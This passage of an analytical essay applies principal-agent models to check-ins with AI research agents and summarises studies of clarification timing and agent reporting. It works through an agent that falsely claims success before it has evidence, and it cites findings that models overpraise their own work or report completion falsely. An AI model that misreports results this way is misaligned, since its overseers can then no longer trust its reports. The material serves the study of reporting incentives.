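|---|---|
| None (decide now) | 0.50 |
| One, on day 4 | 0.535 |
| Two, at the best dates (about days 2 and 6) | 0.648 |
| Every two days | 0.713 |
| Every day | 0.758 |
| Continuous | 0.80 |

A second report adds about 0.11, three times as much as the principal gained from having the first one on its best date. The dates of the two reports matter less than having both. Reports on days 2 and 4 are worth 0.617, and even reports on days 1 and 8 are worth 0.581, more than any single report. A principal who is unsure when evidence will arrive therefore gains more by keeping the right to ask again than by working out the best day to ask once.

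A report on day 2 was worse than no report when it was the only one, but it helps when a second will follow. She can adopt the method early if good news has come and otherwise wait for the second report, so the early one does no harm. With three reports, the best dates are about days 1.4, 3.5 and 7.5, so the gaps widen. The last report needs a long gap before it because she will drop the method if it brings no good news, whereas after an earlier report she can keep waiting.

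The burden of reports limits how often she should ask for them. Moving from reports every two days to daily ones raises the value by 0.045 but adds about 1.8 reports before news arrives, with later reports discounted. If she keeps asking until there is news, and each report lowers her payoff by more than about 0.026, she should stay with every two days. The burden is probably below that for a one-line answer from an honest agent, but it could easily be higher for a report that takes her an afternoon to read.

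The advantage of repeated reports also depends on how quickly results lose value with delay. If the discount rate falls to 1% a day, the best single report comes on about day 9 and is worth 0.89, compared with 0.98 for continuous reporting. A patient principal can wait until the evidence is nearly complete and ask once. Repeated reports help most when an early success is worth much more than a late one and nobody can predict when the evidence will come.

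### Information for the agent

The principal can also give the agent information at a check-in. An agent that broadly shares her goals may still not know which file to use or what form the result should take, and may not realise that it doesn't know.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly such information loses its value. They took 84 tasks from which somebody had removed part of the instructions, and then supplied the missing part at a fixed point during the agent's work. The message read like an afterthought from the user, for example that the result should be a CSV file. The agent could not ask for it. The missing part was one of four kinds:

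- the goal, meaning what the agent should produce;
- an input, such as which data to use;
- a constraint, such as a date range;
- context, meaning background knowledge about the task.

They expected the four kinds of information to lose value at different speeds. In their model, the value of a clarification is at most its initial value multiplied by 1 − *C*, where *C* is the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. They assume the agent cannot undo those actions. A goal shapes nearly everything from the first step, while an input, which the agent may find by exploring, affects only the steps that use it.

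The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests software tool use in short tasks of 6 to 20 actions. TheAgentCompany simulates office work, with 6 to 49 actions per task. SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real software, with 1 to 121 actions per task. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas. Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. They also ran each task with full instructions from the start and, separately, with the information missing throughout. Each model tried each of its tasks three times under each condition, for more than 6,000 runs in all. The scores below are the share of task-and-model pairs with at least one success in three attempts.

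| Missing part supplied | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
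| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, the benefit of supplying a missing goal shrank as the task went on, as the model predicts. Supplying it 10% of the way through brought success almost to the level of full instructions, but about three quarters of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but the agents produced JSON by default. Two of the three AI models had to discard three to five actions and start again when they were told this at the halfway point. When they were told at 90%, all three had already finished the job in the wrong format. Supplying missing inputs had a smaller benefit at first, but some of it lasted until about halfway.

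Gulati and colleagues conclude in the body of their paper that the benefit of clarification declines continuously, with no sharp cutoff. In the abstract, they claim instead that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never received one, but their results do not support this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that received a goal, an input or a constraint as late as 90% of the way through the task still did clearly better than agents that never received it. On MCP-Atlas, agents that received inputs late did fall below the no-clarification baseline, but the drop amounts to about two of 28 task-and-model pairs.

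The steep fall for goals also rests on only 18 pairs, with successes dropping from 14 at the 10% mark to 9 at the 30% mark. The tasks were so short that the 10% mark came after the first or second action, and in a task of six actions the 10% and 30% marks were the same action. The experiment therefore gives some support to settling the goal before an agent starts or immediately afterwards, but it cannot show that an agent with ten days of work has a whole day to settle it.

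The other benchmarks gave less evidence about timing. In TheAgentCompany, agents with full instructions succeeded on only 20% of the goal tasks and none of the constraint tasks, so timing could make little difference. For constraints on MCP-Atlas, full instructions made no difference to success, so there was no benefit to lose by giving the information late. The two benchmarks that tested missing context had only 5 and 12 pairs.

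The flatter decline on SWE-Bench Pro may mean that the assumption about undoing work is too strong for software, since an agent can edit code it has already written. However, part of the flatness is an artefact, because some of these tasks took a single action and all five messages in those tasks arrived at the same moment.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of website tasks, gives more evidence that late information can be useful. It interrupts agents 60% of the way through a task with an update that adds a requirement, makes a correction or removes a detail. When the update added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, completed 91 of 165 tasks, compared with 22 when it never received the update. For corrections, the numbers were 89 and 4. Most of the improvement came within about ten actions of the update.

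The design favours late information, though. Zou and colleagues wrote each update so that the task would have a different answer without it, which kept the baseline low. The updates also did not invalidate earlier progress, so a correct run might only have to change one field in a form. In one example, the user asked for walking and driving times and later gave a different starting point. The successful agent changed the starting point and recalculated the route, while the unsuccessful one left the old starting point in the form. Research is harder to repair this way if several days of trials have used the wrong data.

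### Who should raise the question

So far, the agent received the information whether or not it knew it needed it. Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany in which the agent could ask for information. They told each model that important information might be missing and that it should ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

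Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of the models asks at the best time. For goals, this conclusion rests on the MCP-Atlas curve, because timing had no clear effect on TheAgentCompany's goal tasks. For inputs, both models that asked did so within the period the researchers consider useful. The failure to ask at all is better evidence than poor timing against relying on the agent to raise the question. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may ask more readily.

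An agent that knows what it is missing should often ask before it gets stuck. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search for the missing information, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or get on with work that does not depend on the answer. More independent work can make it better to ask sooner. If the person usually takes an hour to reply and the agent has an hour of other work, it can ask at the start and work while it waits, rather than finish the work first and then sit idle for an hour. The agent can also keep searching in the meantime and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

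When several agents share one person, the best order for answering their questions depends on everything waiting. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules. Wang and colleagues assume that work waits until the information it depends on arrives, so their agent never faces the main danger of an unclear goal, which is building on a wrong guess.

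The running example gives a rough estimate of that danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misunderstood the question and will have to start again once the principal notices. With daily reports from then on, the project is worth 0.758 at the moment of the restart. Discounted to the first day, that is 0.686 if she notices on day 1 and 0.508 if she notices on day 4, a difference of 0.178. Checking on day 1 instead of day 4 is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.178, or about 0.036, in expectation. On day 1 the agent will rarely have a finding that changes her decision, but she can find out whether it is working on the right question.

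## Why an agent with partly shared interests misreports early

Suppose the research lead's agent values a success more than she does. It still loses if she adopts a method that fails, so it has no reason to hide a failure. But it has an incentive to misreport early on, when it has found nothing and would rather adopt the method untested than keep looking.

### Two thresholds for one decision

Escobar and Zhang consider cases like a board that asks a manager to assess a takeover. The manager does not want a bad takeover, but a good one would help his career so much that he is more willing than the board to take the risk. In the model, the principal and the agent each lose 1 if the principal invests in a bad project. A good project is worth *V* to the principal and a larger amount, *W*, to the agent.

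In the running example, *V* is 2, and we now set *W* to 8. The starting belief is still 0.5, the news rates are still λ₁ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.1 a day, and both sides still have a discount rate of *r* = 0.1 a day. The results below are again illustrative calculations from the model.

At a belief of *p*, adopting the method now is worth *pW* − (1 − *p*) to the agent, and waiting for good news is worth *pW*λ₁/(λ₁ + *r*) after the average delay. The two are equal when

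p × [rW/(λ₁ + r) + 1] = 1,

which gives the agent's belief threshold:

p* = (λ₁ + r)/(rW + λ₁ + r).

With *W* = 8, adopting is worth 9*p* − 1 to the agent and waiting is worth 6.4*p*, so the agent's threshold is 1/2.6, or 0.385. The principal's threshold q* has the same form, with *V* in place of *W*, and is 0.714. The starting belief of 0.5 is between the two thresholds, so the principal would wait, but the agent would adopt at once because adopting is worth 3.5 to it and waiting is worth 3.2.

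Waiting a day to see whether the method fails, and adopting it if it does not, would lower the agent's payoff from 3.5 to 3.21, because the chance of catching a failure in one day is too small to make up for the delay.

A higher *W* does not always cause a conflict. With these numbers, the agent wants to adopt at once only if *W* is above 5. An agent with *W* = 4 values success twice as much as the principal does but would still wait for good news, so the principal could rely on its reports from the first day. There is also no conflict if the principal's threshold is below the starting belief, since she would then adopt at once and would not need the agent.

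### The one lie worth telling

Suppose the research lead says she will adopt the method as soon as the agent reports that it works. If the agent has good news, it reports immediately, because it wants the method adopted as early as possible. If it has bad news, it reports that too, because it would lose 1 if she adopted a failed method. But if it has found nothing, it claims success, because at the start claiming success is worth 3.5 to it and saying it has found nothing is worth 3.2.

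The agent would do this on Monday morning, before running any trials. She would then learn nothing from the claim. Her belief would stay at 0.5, and adopting the method would be worth 0.50 to her, the same as without the agent.

Reports of failure are credible throughout. If the agent reports on the first day that "it doesn't work", the research lead can believe it and give the agent something else to do, even though she could not yet believe a report that "it works". The absence of a failure report is mildly encouraging but not enough to act on. After a day and a half without one, her belief that it works has risen only to 0.54, well short of the 0.714 she needs.

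This depends on the agent losing something when the team adopts a bad method. An agent that gained whenever its proposals were adopted, whether or not they worked, would claim success even after proving that the method failed. In the 2019 version of their paper, Escobar and Zhang note that if the two sides still disagree once they know the truth, the principal cannot get any useful information.

### How silence brings the two sides together

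The agent wants to adopt the method untested only at first. In this example, good news would come faster than bad, so each day without news makes it less likely that the method works. The odds that it works, *p*/(1 − *p*), start at 1 and are multiplied by e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)*t*) after *t* days without news. The agent's belief *p* therefore falls to 0.43 after one day and 0.35 after two.

Once its belief falls to 0.385, the agent also prefers to wait for good news. The odds at that threshold are (λ₁ + *r*)/(*rW*) = 0.625, so the date on which the two sides come to agree is

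t* = ln[(p₀/(1 − p₀)) × Wr/(λ₁ + r)]/(λ₁ − λ₀),

where *p*₀ is the starting belief. Here that is ln(1.6)/0.3, or day 1.57. From then on, an agent that has found nothing gains by saying so, provided that the principal keeps listening and acts on good news at once.

The early conflict matters because an agent usually has nothing to report at that stage. On day 1.57, there is a 23% chance that it has good news, a 7% chance of bad news and a 69% chance of neither. If she acts on claims before then, most of them will probably be unfounded.

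The date depends on the agent's preferences. Doubling *W* to 16 delays it from day 1.57 to day 3.9, and each further doubling adds another 2.3 days. The date also depends on how much the agent learns from silence. If good and bad news arrive at nearly the same rate, silence hardly changes the agent's belief and the conflict lasts much longer, and if the rates are equal, the conflict never ends.

If bad news would come faster than good, silence makes both sides more optimistic. This can happen in research when a flawed method fails in the first trial but a sound one takes weeks to confirm. Escobar and Zhang show that the two sides still come to agree, but now because enough silence makes the principal confident enough to adopt the method too.

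### Why another chance to report makes the agent honest sooner

So far the agent could report at any moment. It has much more reason to lie if it can report only once and the principal must then decide. If it admits that it has found nothing, the principal will usually end the project and the agent will get 0. Claiming success is worth 9*p* − 1 to the agent, which stays above 0 until its belief *p* falls to 1/9, after ln(8)/0.3 = 6.9 days.

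With an honest agent, the best date for a single report is day 4, when it is worth 0.535 to the principal. A biased agent claims success on that day unless it has proved the method a failure. It makes about half of these claims when it has no result, so a claim raises the principal's belief that the method works only from 0.5 to 0.6. She still adopts the method, but after the four-day delay her expected payoff is 0.446, less than the 0.50 she gets by deciding at once.

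Changing the day of the report does not help. Before day 2.3, even an honest agent's only report is worth less than deciding at once. If she waits until day 6.9, when the agent becomes honest, the report is worth 0.469, and she does better to decide without it. This suits the agent, which prefers that she adopt the method at once.

Repeated reports change the agent's calculation. It compares claiming success now with admitting that it has found nothing and reporting again later, so its payoff from honesty depends on how soon the next report comes. Suppose it has found nothing by day 2.5, when its belief is 0.32. Claiming success is worth 1.89 to it. Honesty is worth:

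- 0 if this is its only report;
- 1.83 if it can report again every two days;
- 1.95 if it can report again every day;
- 2.05 if it can report at any moment.

On day 2.5, the agent therefore lies if the next report is two days away and tells the truth if it is one day away. This follows from the truth-telling condition, under which the agent is honest only if honesty is worth at least as much to it as lying. If later reports come every Δ days, honesty is worth 8*p* × *v*(Δ), where *v*(Δ), from the earlier formula for repeated reports, is the average share of a success's value that remains after the wait. Lying is worth 9*p* − 1, so the agent is honest once 9*p* − 1 is no more than 8*p* × *v*(Δ). The table gives the earliest date for a first report that meets this condition and the value to the principal if she starts listening then. For comparison, it repeats the values for an agent that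 shares her goals.

| Reports | Value with shared goals | First honest date with *W* = 8 | Value with *W* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (decide now) | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| One | 0.535 | Day 6.9 | 0.469 |
| Two | 0.648 | Day 4.4 | 0.593 |
| Every two days | 0.713 | Day 2.77 | 0.686 |
| Every day | 0.758 | Day 2.20 | 0.722 |
| Continuous | 0.80 | Day 1.57 | 0.764 |

With two reports, the second comes on day 8.4. By then the agent's belief is so low that the agent reports honestly, even though it will not get another chance.

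A second report therefore gives the principal newer information and lets her believe the first report more than two days earlier than she could if it were the only one. The agent is useless to her with one report, but with daily reports starting on day 2.20, she gets nearly all the value an honest agent would provide.

She can still ask questions before the first honest date if she doesn't act on a claim of success. An early check-in can reveal a failure or show that the agent has misunderstood the question, but she can't use it to decide whether to adopt the method. The starting date also matters if reports follow a fixed calendar. If they come at the end of each day, the first claim she can believe comes on day 3, and the value falls from 0.722 to 0.687.

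All of this assumes that the agent expects the project to continue after it admits to having nothing. Suppose it reports daily but thinks each admission has a 10% chance of making the principal cancel the project. It then becomes honest on about day 4 instead of day 2.2. If the chance is 20%, it becomes honest on day 4.9. A principal who sometimes cancels after hearing "nothing yet" is likely to hear it less often, and to hear more unfounded claims of success.

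### How much impatience the lie requires

The agent claims success early because waiting lowers the value of a good outcome. If delay did not lower that value, the agent could wait for proof and lose nothing, so it would never want to adopt the method untested, however much it valued success.

The agent's discount rate can differ from the principal's. With the starting belief at 0.5, the agent has an early conflict with her only if its discount rate is above λ₁/(*W* − 1). In the example, that is 0.4/7, or about 0.057 a day. The principal's rate is 0.1 a day. An agent with a rate of 0.05 would care less about delay and would be honest from the start, even though it values success four times as much as she does.

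| Agent's discount rate per day | First honest date with continuous reports |
|---|---|
| Below 0.057 | From the start |
| 0.1 | Day 1.57 |
| 0.2 | Day 3.3 |
| 0.5 | Day 5.0 |
| 1 | Day 5.8 |
| No limit | Day 6.9 |

The date in the last row is the same as for an agent that can report only once, because an agent too impatient to value later payoffs is in the same position as one with no later chance to report.

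Escobar and Zhang assume that both sides have the same discount rate. They say their results broadly hold if the principal is at least as patient as the agent. In the example with a rate of 0.05, the principal is less patient than the agent, and the early conflict disappears.

The timing of advice can matter for reasons other than impatience. Frug (2014), in *Strategic Learning And Information Transmission*, studies an expert who learns gradually and whose advice nobody can verify. He finds that gradual learning can make the advice more informative, even if the decision-maker cannot see how the expert is learning. Putting the expert under pressure can then help both sides, even when neither has an outside reason to hurry.

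Overconfidence can also produce early claims. Suppose the agent has exactly the principal's payoffs and patience but starts out 90% sure that the method works. It would want her to adopt the method at once, and without any news its belief would take 4.3 days to fall to the shared threshold of 0.714. Until then, it would claim success if it thought she would act on the claim. An engineering post on long-running coding agents by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that this is a realistic concern. When Anthropic's agents assessed their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

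### What could make an AI agent impatient

It is not obvious why an AI agent would mind waiting. Several studies have tried to measure how language models trade off rewards against delay. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a different sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. If a model's choices were consistent enough, it calculated the annual interest rate that best fit them.

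Some models' choices don't fit such a rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a smaller sum soon or a larger one later, and most models' choices looked inconsistent with standard discounting. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* warns that the functions economists use for human impatience may not be the best ones for AI agents, so the 2026 study proposes fitting a function to a model's choices and checking whether the result is stable across contexts.

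A model's stated impatience may also be an imitation of people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller sum now. The model said it would wait once the immediate offer fell to 14 cents. When the user asked how it knew, it replied that it had no inherent sense of time and had estimated a discount rate common in experiments on people. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached an answer, but this account is plausible.

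Even an agent that applied this rate to its research would probably not be impatient enough to lie in the running example. Switching between 15 and 14 cents implies a discount rate of 1.0% to 1.3% a day, well below the 5.7% needed. At a rate that low, the agent would want to adopt the method untested only if *W* were above 30. In the continuously compounded form that *EconEvals* uses, 5.7% a day is about 2,100% a year, so ordinary financial impatience is too weak to matter over a project of a few days.

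The task itself is a more likely source of haste. The agent might learn from its instructions or its training that the principal is in a hurry without learning how much she minds a failure. An agent that adopted her discount rate of 10% a day but valued success at 8 would match the agent in the example.

The agent might also expect somebody to cancel the project. If cancellation could happen at any moment, at a constant rate, and would leave the agent with nothing, that rate adds to the agent's discount rate. An agent that does not discount at all, but expects the project to last ten more days on average before somebody cancels it, behaves like one with a discount rate of 0.1 per day.

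A known time limit has a different effect. Suppose an agent reports continuously and does not discount. If it is sure it has ten days, it will be honest throughout, because it would nearly always find good news by then if the method worked. If it thinks it has only five days, it will wait until they are up and then claim success unless it has found a failure. So the agent's belief about how much time it has left can matter as much as the actual time.

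This resembles what some developers call context anxiety. Anthropic reports that some models start to wrap up their work too soon as they approach what they believe is their context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that summarising the earlier conversation to make room was not enough, and the developers had to start a fresh agent with a handover note from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the developers could drop the restarts. A principal therefore can't assume that a new model will wrap up too soon because an earlier one did.

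*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of context anxiety. It traces the problem in part to models' poor estimates of how many tokens a task will take, and shows that models can learn other strategies for long problems that avoid it. But the failure it describes is giving up too early on a problem the model could have solved. An agent that gives up and admits it has found nothing may waste the principal's money, but it does not mislead her about the method. The study would support Escobar and Zhang's account only if context anxiety also made agents claim results they do not have.

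### False claims of success that may only be mistakes

AI agents sometimes claim success too early. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested ten models as embodied agents, which carry out tasks by moving around and handling objects. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal.

This looks like the uninformed agent's lie, but some of the same models also made the opposite error. They often used up their whole budget without reporting that they had finished, even when they had reached the goal. InternVL3.5-38B's rate of missing reports was 66.1%. An agent that wanted to finish quickly would not use up its budget this way. A simpler explanation for both errors is that the models are bad at judging whether they have finished.

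Premature claims of completion are also rare in some settings. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) asked eight deployed agents to mark a task as complete when they finished it. They stopped with a premature claim of completion in 1.6% of runs and without the required marker in 22.7%. Many of the missing markers may have been formatting errors, so the figures do not show that agents underreport completion. But they suggest that a principal who guards only against premature claims will miss the more common reporting failure, which is stopping without the marker.

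The cause of a false report matters because the remedy in Escobar and Zhang's model works through the agent's incentives. The promise of another report tomorrow gives a strategic agent a reason to admit that it has found nothing today, but it doesn't correct an agent that mistakenly thinks it has finished. To tell the two apart, researchers could give the same unfinished task to two groups of agents and tell only one group that they can report again. If false claims were less common in the group that was told, those agents would be responding to something like the incentive in the model.

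### What the calculation takes for granted

The dates in the example look more exact than they would be in practice because the model assumes that news is conclusive, that learning takes no effort or resources from the agent, and that the principal knows the agent's preferences.

If news is inconclusive, the agent's belief rises and falls as trial results come in. Escobar and Zhang say this case is hard to analyse when only the agent sees the evidence. There may be no single date after which the agent is honest. A run of good trials could push its belief back above its own threshold while the principal still wants more proof, and an agent that had been honest might then exaggerate.

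An agent that finds learning burdensome has another reason to want a quick decision. In their 2019 version, Escobar and Zhang make the agent worse off for each unit of time it spends learning, which the principal cannot verify. The agent can now lie about the work as well as the result, by saying that it looked and found nothing when it did not look. If it could decide for itself, it would adopt the method above one threshold, give up below a lower one, and keep learning only between them. An AI agent may not mind the effort, but it could face a similar tradeoff if it had to save tokens for other tasks.

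The third assumption is the most awkward for the principal, because she needs to know *W* to work out when to start believing the agent. Suppose she thinks *W* is 8 and acts on any claim of success from day 1.57, but *W* is really 16. An agent with no news will still claim success on that day, so her expected payoff will be 0.489 instead of 0.764, slightly less than if she had decided at the start. If she makes the opposite mistake and waits until day 3.9 for an agent whose *W* is only 8, she gets 0.650 instead of 0.764, a loss of 0.114. Waiting until day 3.9 would also have given her 0.650 with the more biased agent, so believing that agent too soon lowers her payoff by 0.161, about 1.4 times as much.

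## Delaying action on good news, and whether the principal can bind herself

The research lead can trust her agent's claims of success from day 1.57, but there is a 23% chance that the agent finds good news before then. If she ignores every earlier claim, that news may go unused for up to a day and a half. Escobar and Zhang show that she can do better by accepting reports from the start and promising to act on good news only after a delay, which shrinks as the research goes on.

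### How a shrinking delay keeps the agent honest

An agent with no news is tempted to claim success because another day of research normally delays adoption by a day. The principal can shorten that delay by acting faster on later good news. Suppose she adopts the method five days after good news that arrives today, but four and a half days after good news that arrives tomorrow. Another day of research then delays adoption by only half a day.

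The right delay follows from the truth-telling condition. Write τ(*t*) for the date on which she adopts the method after a claim of success on day *t*. An agent with no news can claim success now, or it can keep looking for a short time *dt* and claim success then if it still has nothing. Looking a little longer moves adoption from τ(*t*) to τ(*t* + *dt*). It also gives the agent a chance of (1 − *p*)λ₀*dt* of finding out that the method fails, which saves it a loss of 1. The two options are equally good when

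λ₀(1 − p) = r τ′(t) × [pW − (1 − p)].

The left side is the rate at which further research saves the agent from failures. The right side is the rate at which postponement erodes the value it puts on adoption. Rearranging gives the slope of the schedule:

τ′(t) = λ₀(1 − p) / (r[pW − (1 − p)]).

If the agent strictly preferred honesty at some date before *t\**, the principal could shorten the delay there and still hear the truth. The best scheme therefore keeps the agent exactly indifferent until *t\**, the date from which it would be honest anyway. A delay after that date would only waste time, and it would also make early honesty less attractive, so τ(*t*) = *t* from *t\** on. Working backwards from there gives

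τ(t) = t* − (λ₀/r) ∫ ds / [W pₛ/(1 − pₛ) − 1],

where the integral runs from *t* to *t\**. This is the contract without a deadline in Escobar and Zhang's main theorem.

In the running example, the slope at the start is 0.05/(0.1 × 3.5), or one seventh. An agent that delays a claim by an hour therefore delays adoption by less than nine minutes. Just before day 1.57 the slope is one quarter, so an hour's delay in the claim delays adoption by 15 minutes.

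| Agent reports good news on | Principal adopts on | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Day 0.5 | Day 1.35 | 0.85 |
| Day 1 | Day 1.44 | 0.44 |
| Day 1.5 | Day 1.55 | 0.05 |
| Day 1.57 or later | The same day | None |

An agent with good news has no reason to delay reporting it, because a later report always means later adoption. The scheme is worth 0.771 to the principal, compared with 0.764 if she ignores all claims before day 1.57 and 0.80 if she could watch the research herself. The gain over ignoring early claims is small because even the earliest good news brings adoption forward by only 0.3 days, about seven hours.

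The agent must not be able to take a claim back. Suppose it claims success on day 0 without evidence and keeps testing until day 1.27. If it then learns that the method fails, it would like to withdraw the claim, and the principal would be glad to let it. But the option to withdraw makes the early lie safer. In the example, honesty and a lie that the agent has to stand by are both worth 3.08 to it at the start, while a lie that it can withdraw is worth 3.14. Escobar and Zhang rule out withdrawals for this reason and note that allowing them would leave the principal worse off.

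She could also use a lottery instead of a delay. If she adopted at once with 88% probability after a claim on day 0, and otherwise never adopted, both sides would have the same expected payoffs as if she waited 1.27 days. Escobar and Zhang show that such lotteries never beat the best schedule of delays when both sides have the same discount rate. When the agent is more patient than the principal, the best scheme does use lotteries, because delay then hurts the principal more than it deters the agent.

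### When to act without good news

So far the principal adopts the method only if the agent reports good news, however long that takes. She can also set a deadline, a date on which she will adopt it even if the agent has found nothing, provided that it has not reported a failure. (Deadlines that end an unfinished project serve a different purpose.)

A deadline helps the principal by shortening the delays before it. At the deadline, she adopts the method whether the agent claims success or admits having nothing, so the agent gains nothing by lying and she needs no delay. If she postpones the deadline by a week, she has to keep the agent honest for that week too. This requires a delay at the old deadline and a longer delay at every earlier date, since each date's delay depends on what the agent can expect afterwards. With the later deadline, she learns more before she has to act without news,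 but she is slower to act on good news when it comes.

In the running example she should not set a deadline. The best one would be day 0, which just means adopting the method at once for 0.50. A deadline becomes useful if silence tells the agent less. Suppose that bad news arrives as quickly as good news, at a rate of 0.4 a day, and that everything else stays the same. Silence then leaves the agent's belief at 0.5, and the early conflict never ends. The slope of the schedule is constant at 4/7. With a deadline on day *T*, the scheme is worth

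0.875e^(−0.043T) − 0.375e^(−0.5T)

to the principal. The table shows the tradeoff.

| Deadline | Adoption after good news on day 0 | Chance of adopting a method that fails | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 (adopt now) | – | 50% | 0.50 |
| Day 2 | Day 0.9 | 22% | 0.665 |
| Day 3.5 | Day 1.5 | 12% | 0.688 |
| Day 6 | Day 2.6 | 5% | 0.658 |
| Day 10 | Day 4.3 | 1% | 0.567 |

With the best deadline, day 3.5, she accepts a one-in-eight chance of adopting a method that fails. She could almost eliminate that chance by waiting until day 10, but she would then have to delay acting on early good news for more than four days.

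Escobar and Zhang prove that the best contract either has a deadline before *t\** or has none. At *t\**, an agent with no news is indifferent between adopting the method immediately and waiting indefinitely for good news. A later deadline cannot work because adopting without news at that point would be worse for the agent than either option, so it would claim success at *t\** instead.

Which form is better depends on the payoffs. If the agent values success only a little more than the principal does, *t\** comes early and she doesn't need a deadline. If the agent's *W* is very high, she would have to keep imposing long delays for much of the project, and a deadline avoids most of them. A deadline also suits a principal who loses relatively little from a failure. Escobar and Zhang contrast a drug regulator with a company board considering an acquisition. Approving a harmful drug would do so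 much damage that the regulator should keep a long review. The board could partly reverse the acquisition, so it should set a date and go ahead unless it hears bad news.

The same approach still works if the agent finds the research burdensome, as long as the burden is small enough. In their 2019 version, Escobar and Zhang show that delays and a deadline can then get the agent both to do the work and to report it honestly. As in the earlier result, a longer period of learning requires longer delays.

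### Whether she can keep the promise

The principal will regret the delay as soon as it applies. If the agent reports good news on day 0 and she believes it, adopting the method at once is worth 2 to her, while waiting until day 1.27 is worth only 1.76. Waiting also lowers the agent's payoff, from 8 to 7.05. Both would prefer to drop the delay, and nobody else has a reason to object. But if the agent expects her to drop it, it will claim success on Monday morning with no evidence, and her payoff will return to 0.50.

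A principal who sets a deadline must also promise not to extend it. In the example with equal news rates, suppose the agent truthfully reports on day 3.5 that it has found nothing. The principal's belief is then 0.5, well below her threshold of 0.714, so she would like to give the agent another week. An agent that foresees this extension has a reason to claim success before the deadline.

Escobar and Zhang assume that she can keep both promises. They also describe a way to leave her fewer day-to-day decisions by letting the agent set the adoption date itself within limits. On day 0 it may commit to any date from day 1.27 on, or wait and choose later. The earliest date it may choose moves with the schedule, and from day 1.57 it may adopt at any time. She still has to refrain from taking this authority back. A physical constraint would be more reliable, for instance if the computers needed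 to train with the new method were unavailable until Tuesday.

In the running example, the ability to commit adds at most 0.007 to the 0.764 the principal can get without it, a gain of less than 1%. She needs no promise to ignore claims before day 1.57, because she has no reason to act on them, and after that date both sides want her to act on good news at once.

Commitment is worth somewhat more when the agent is more biased.

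| Agent's value of success (*W*) | Ignoring claims before *t\** | Shrinking delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.771 |
| 16 | 0.650 | 0.671 |
| 32 | 0.530 | 0.556 |

With these news rates, the gain never rises much above 0.03. Once *W* passes about 46, both approaches are so slow that she does better by adopting the method on the first day.

Commitment adds more when the two sides' views do not move closer during silence. With equal news rates and no commitment, she can rely only on reports of failure, so she waits until a set date and adopts the method unless she has heard one. The best date is day 2.3, which is worth 0.636 to her. The best scheme with commitment is worth 0.688, so the ability to bind herself adds at most about 0.05, which is modest next to the 0.14 she gains from the agent without it. If a research lead cannot make credible promises, that probably matters less than whether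 her agent's belief changes while it has no news.

### Agents that want to act late

The direction of the agent's bias can determine whether commitment matters. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, study an agent that knows everything from the outset and advises on when to act. In their example, an oil company is deciding when to start drilling. Everyone can see the oil price, but only the regional manager knows how much oil the field holds. Drilling is worth θ*X* − *I* to head office, where θ is the size of the field, *X* is the oil price and *I* is the cost of drilling. The manager gets an extra *b* from drilling, so he wants to drill at a lower price than head office does, and therefore earlier, if *b* is positive, and to wait for a higher price if *b* is negative.

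A manager who wants to drill later than head office does can give honest advice even though head office has promised him nothing. He stays silent until the price reaches his own preferred level and then recommends drilling. His recommendation tells head office how large the field is, and it realises that it should have started sooner. Since it can't go back, its best option is to drill at once. The manager knows this, so he has no reason to distort his recommendation. Grenadier and colleagues prove that head office does as well this way as under the best rule it could have committed to in advance.

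Head office does not wait for the manager indefinitely. In one of their illustrations, the manager holds out for a price 25% above head office's ideal, and the size of the field is equally likely to be anything from 0.15 to 1. Head office follows his advice for fields larger than 0.25, which is about 88% of cases. If the price climbs past the level at which he would have recommended drilling a field of size 0.25, head office drills without hearing from him, because what he knows about the remaining small fields is no longer worth the delay.

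A manager who wants to drill early is in a worse position. If he recommends drilling at his preferred price, head office works out the size of the field and decides to wait for a better price. He foresees this and distorts his advice, so head office learns only roughly how large the field is. Repeated conversations then do no better than a single one at the start. In this case, head office benefits from being able to commit. If the manager's bias is small, head office gains by handing him the decision outright. It can always gain by handing over the decision at the right moment, which achieves the best outcome possible with commitment.

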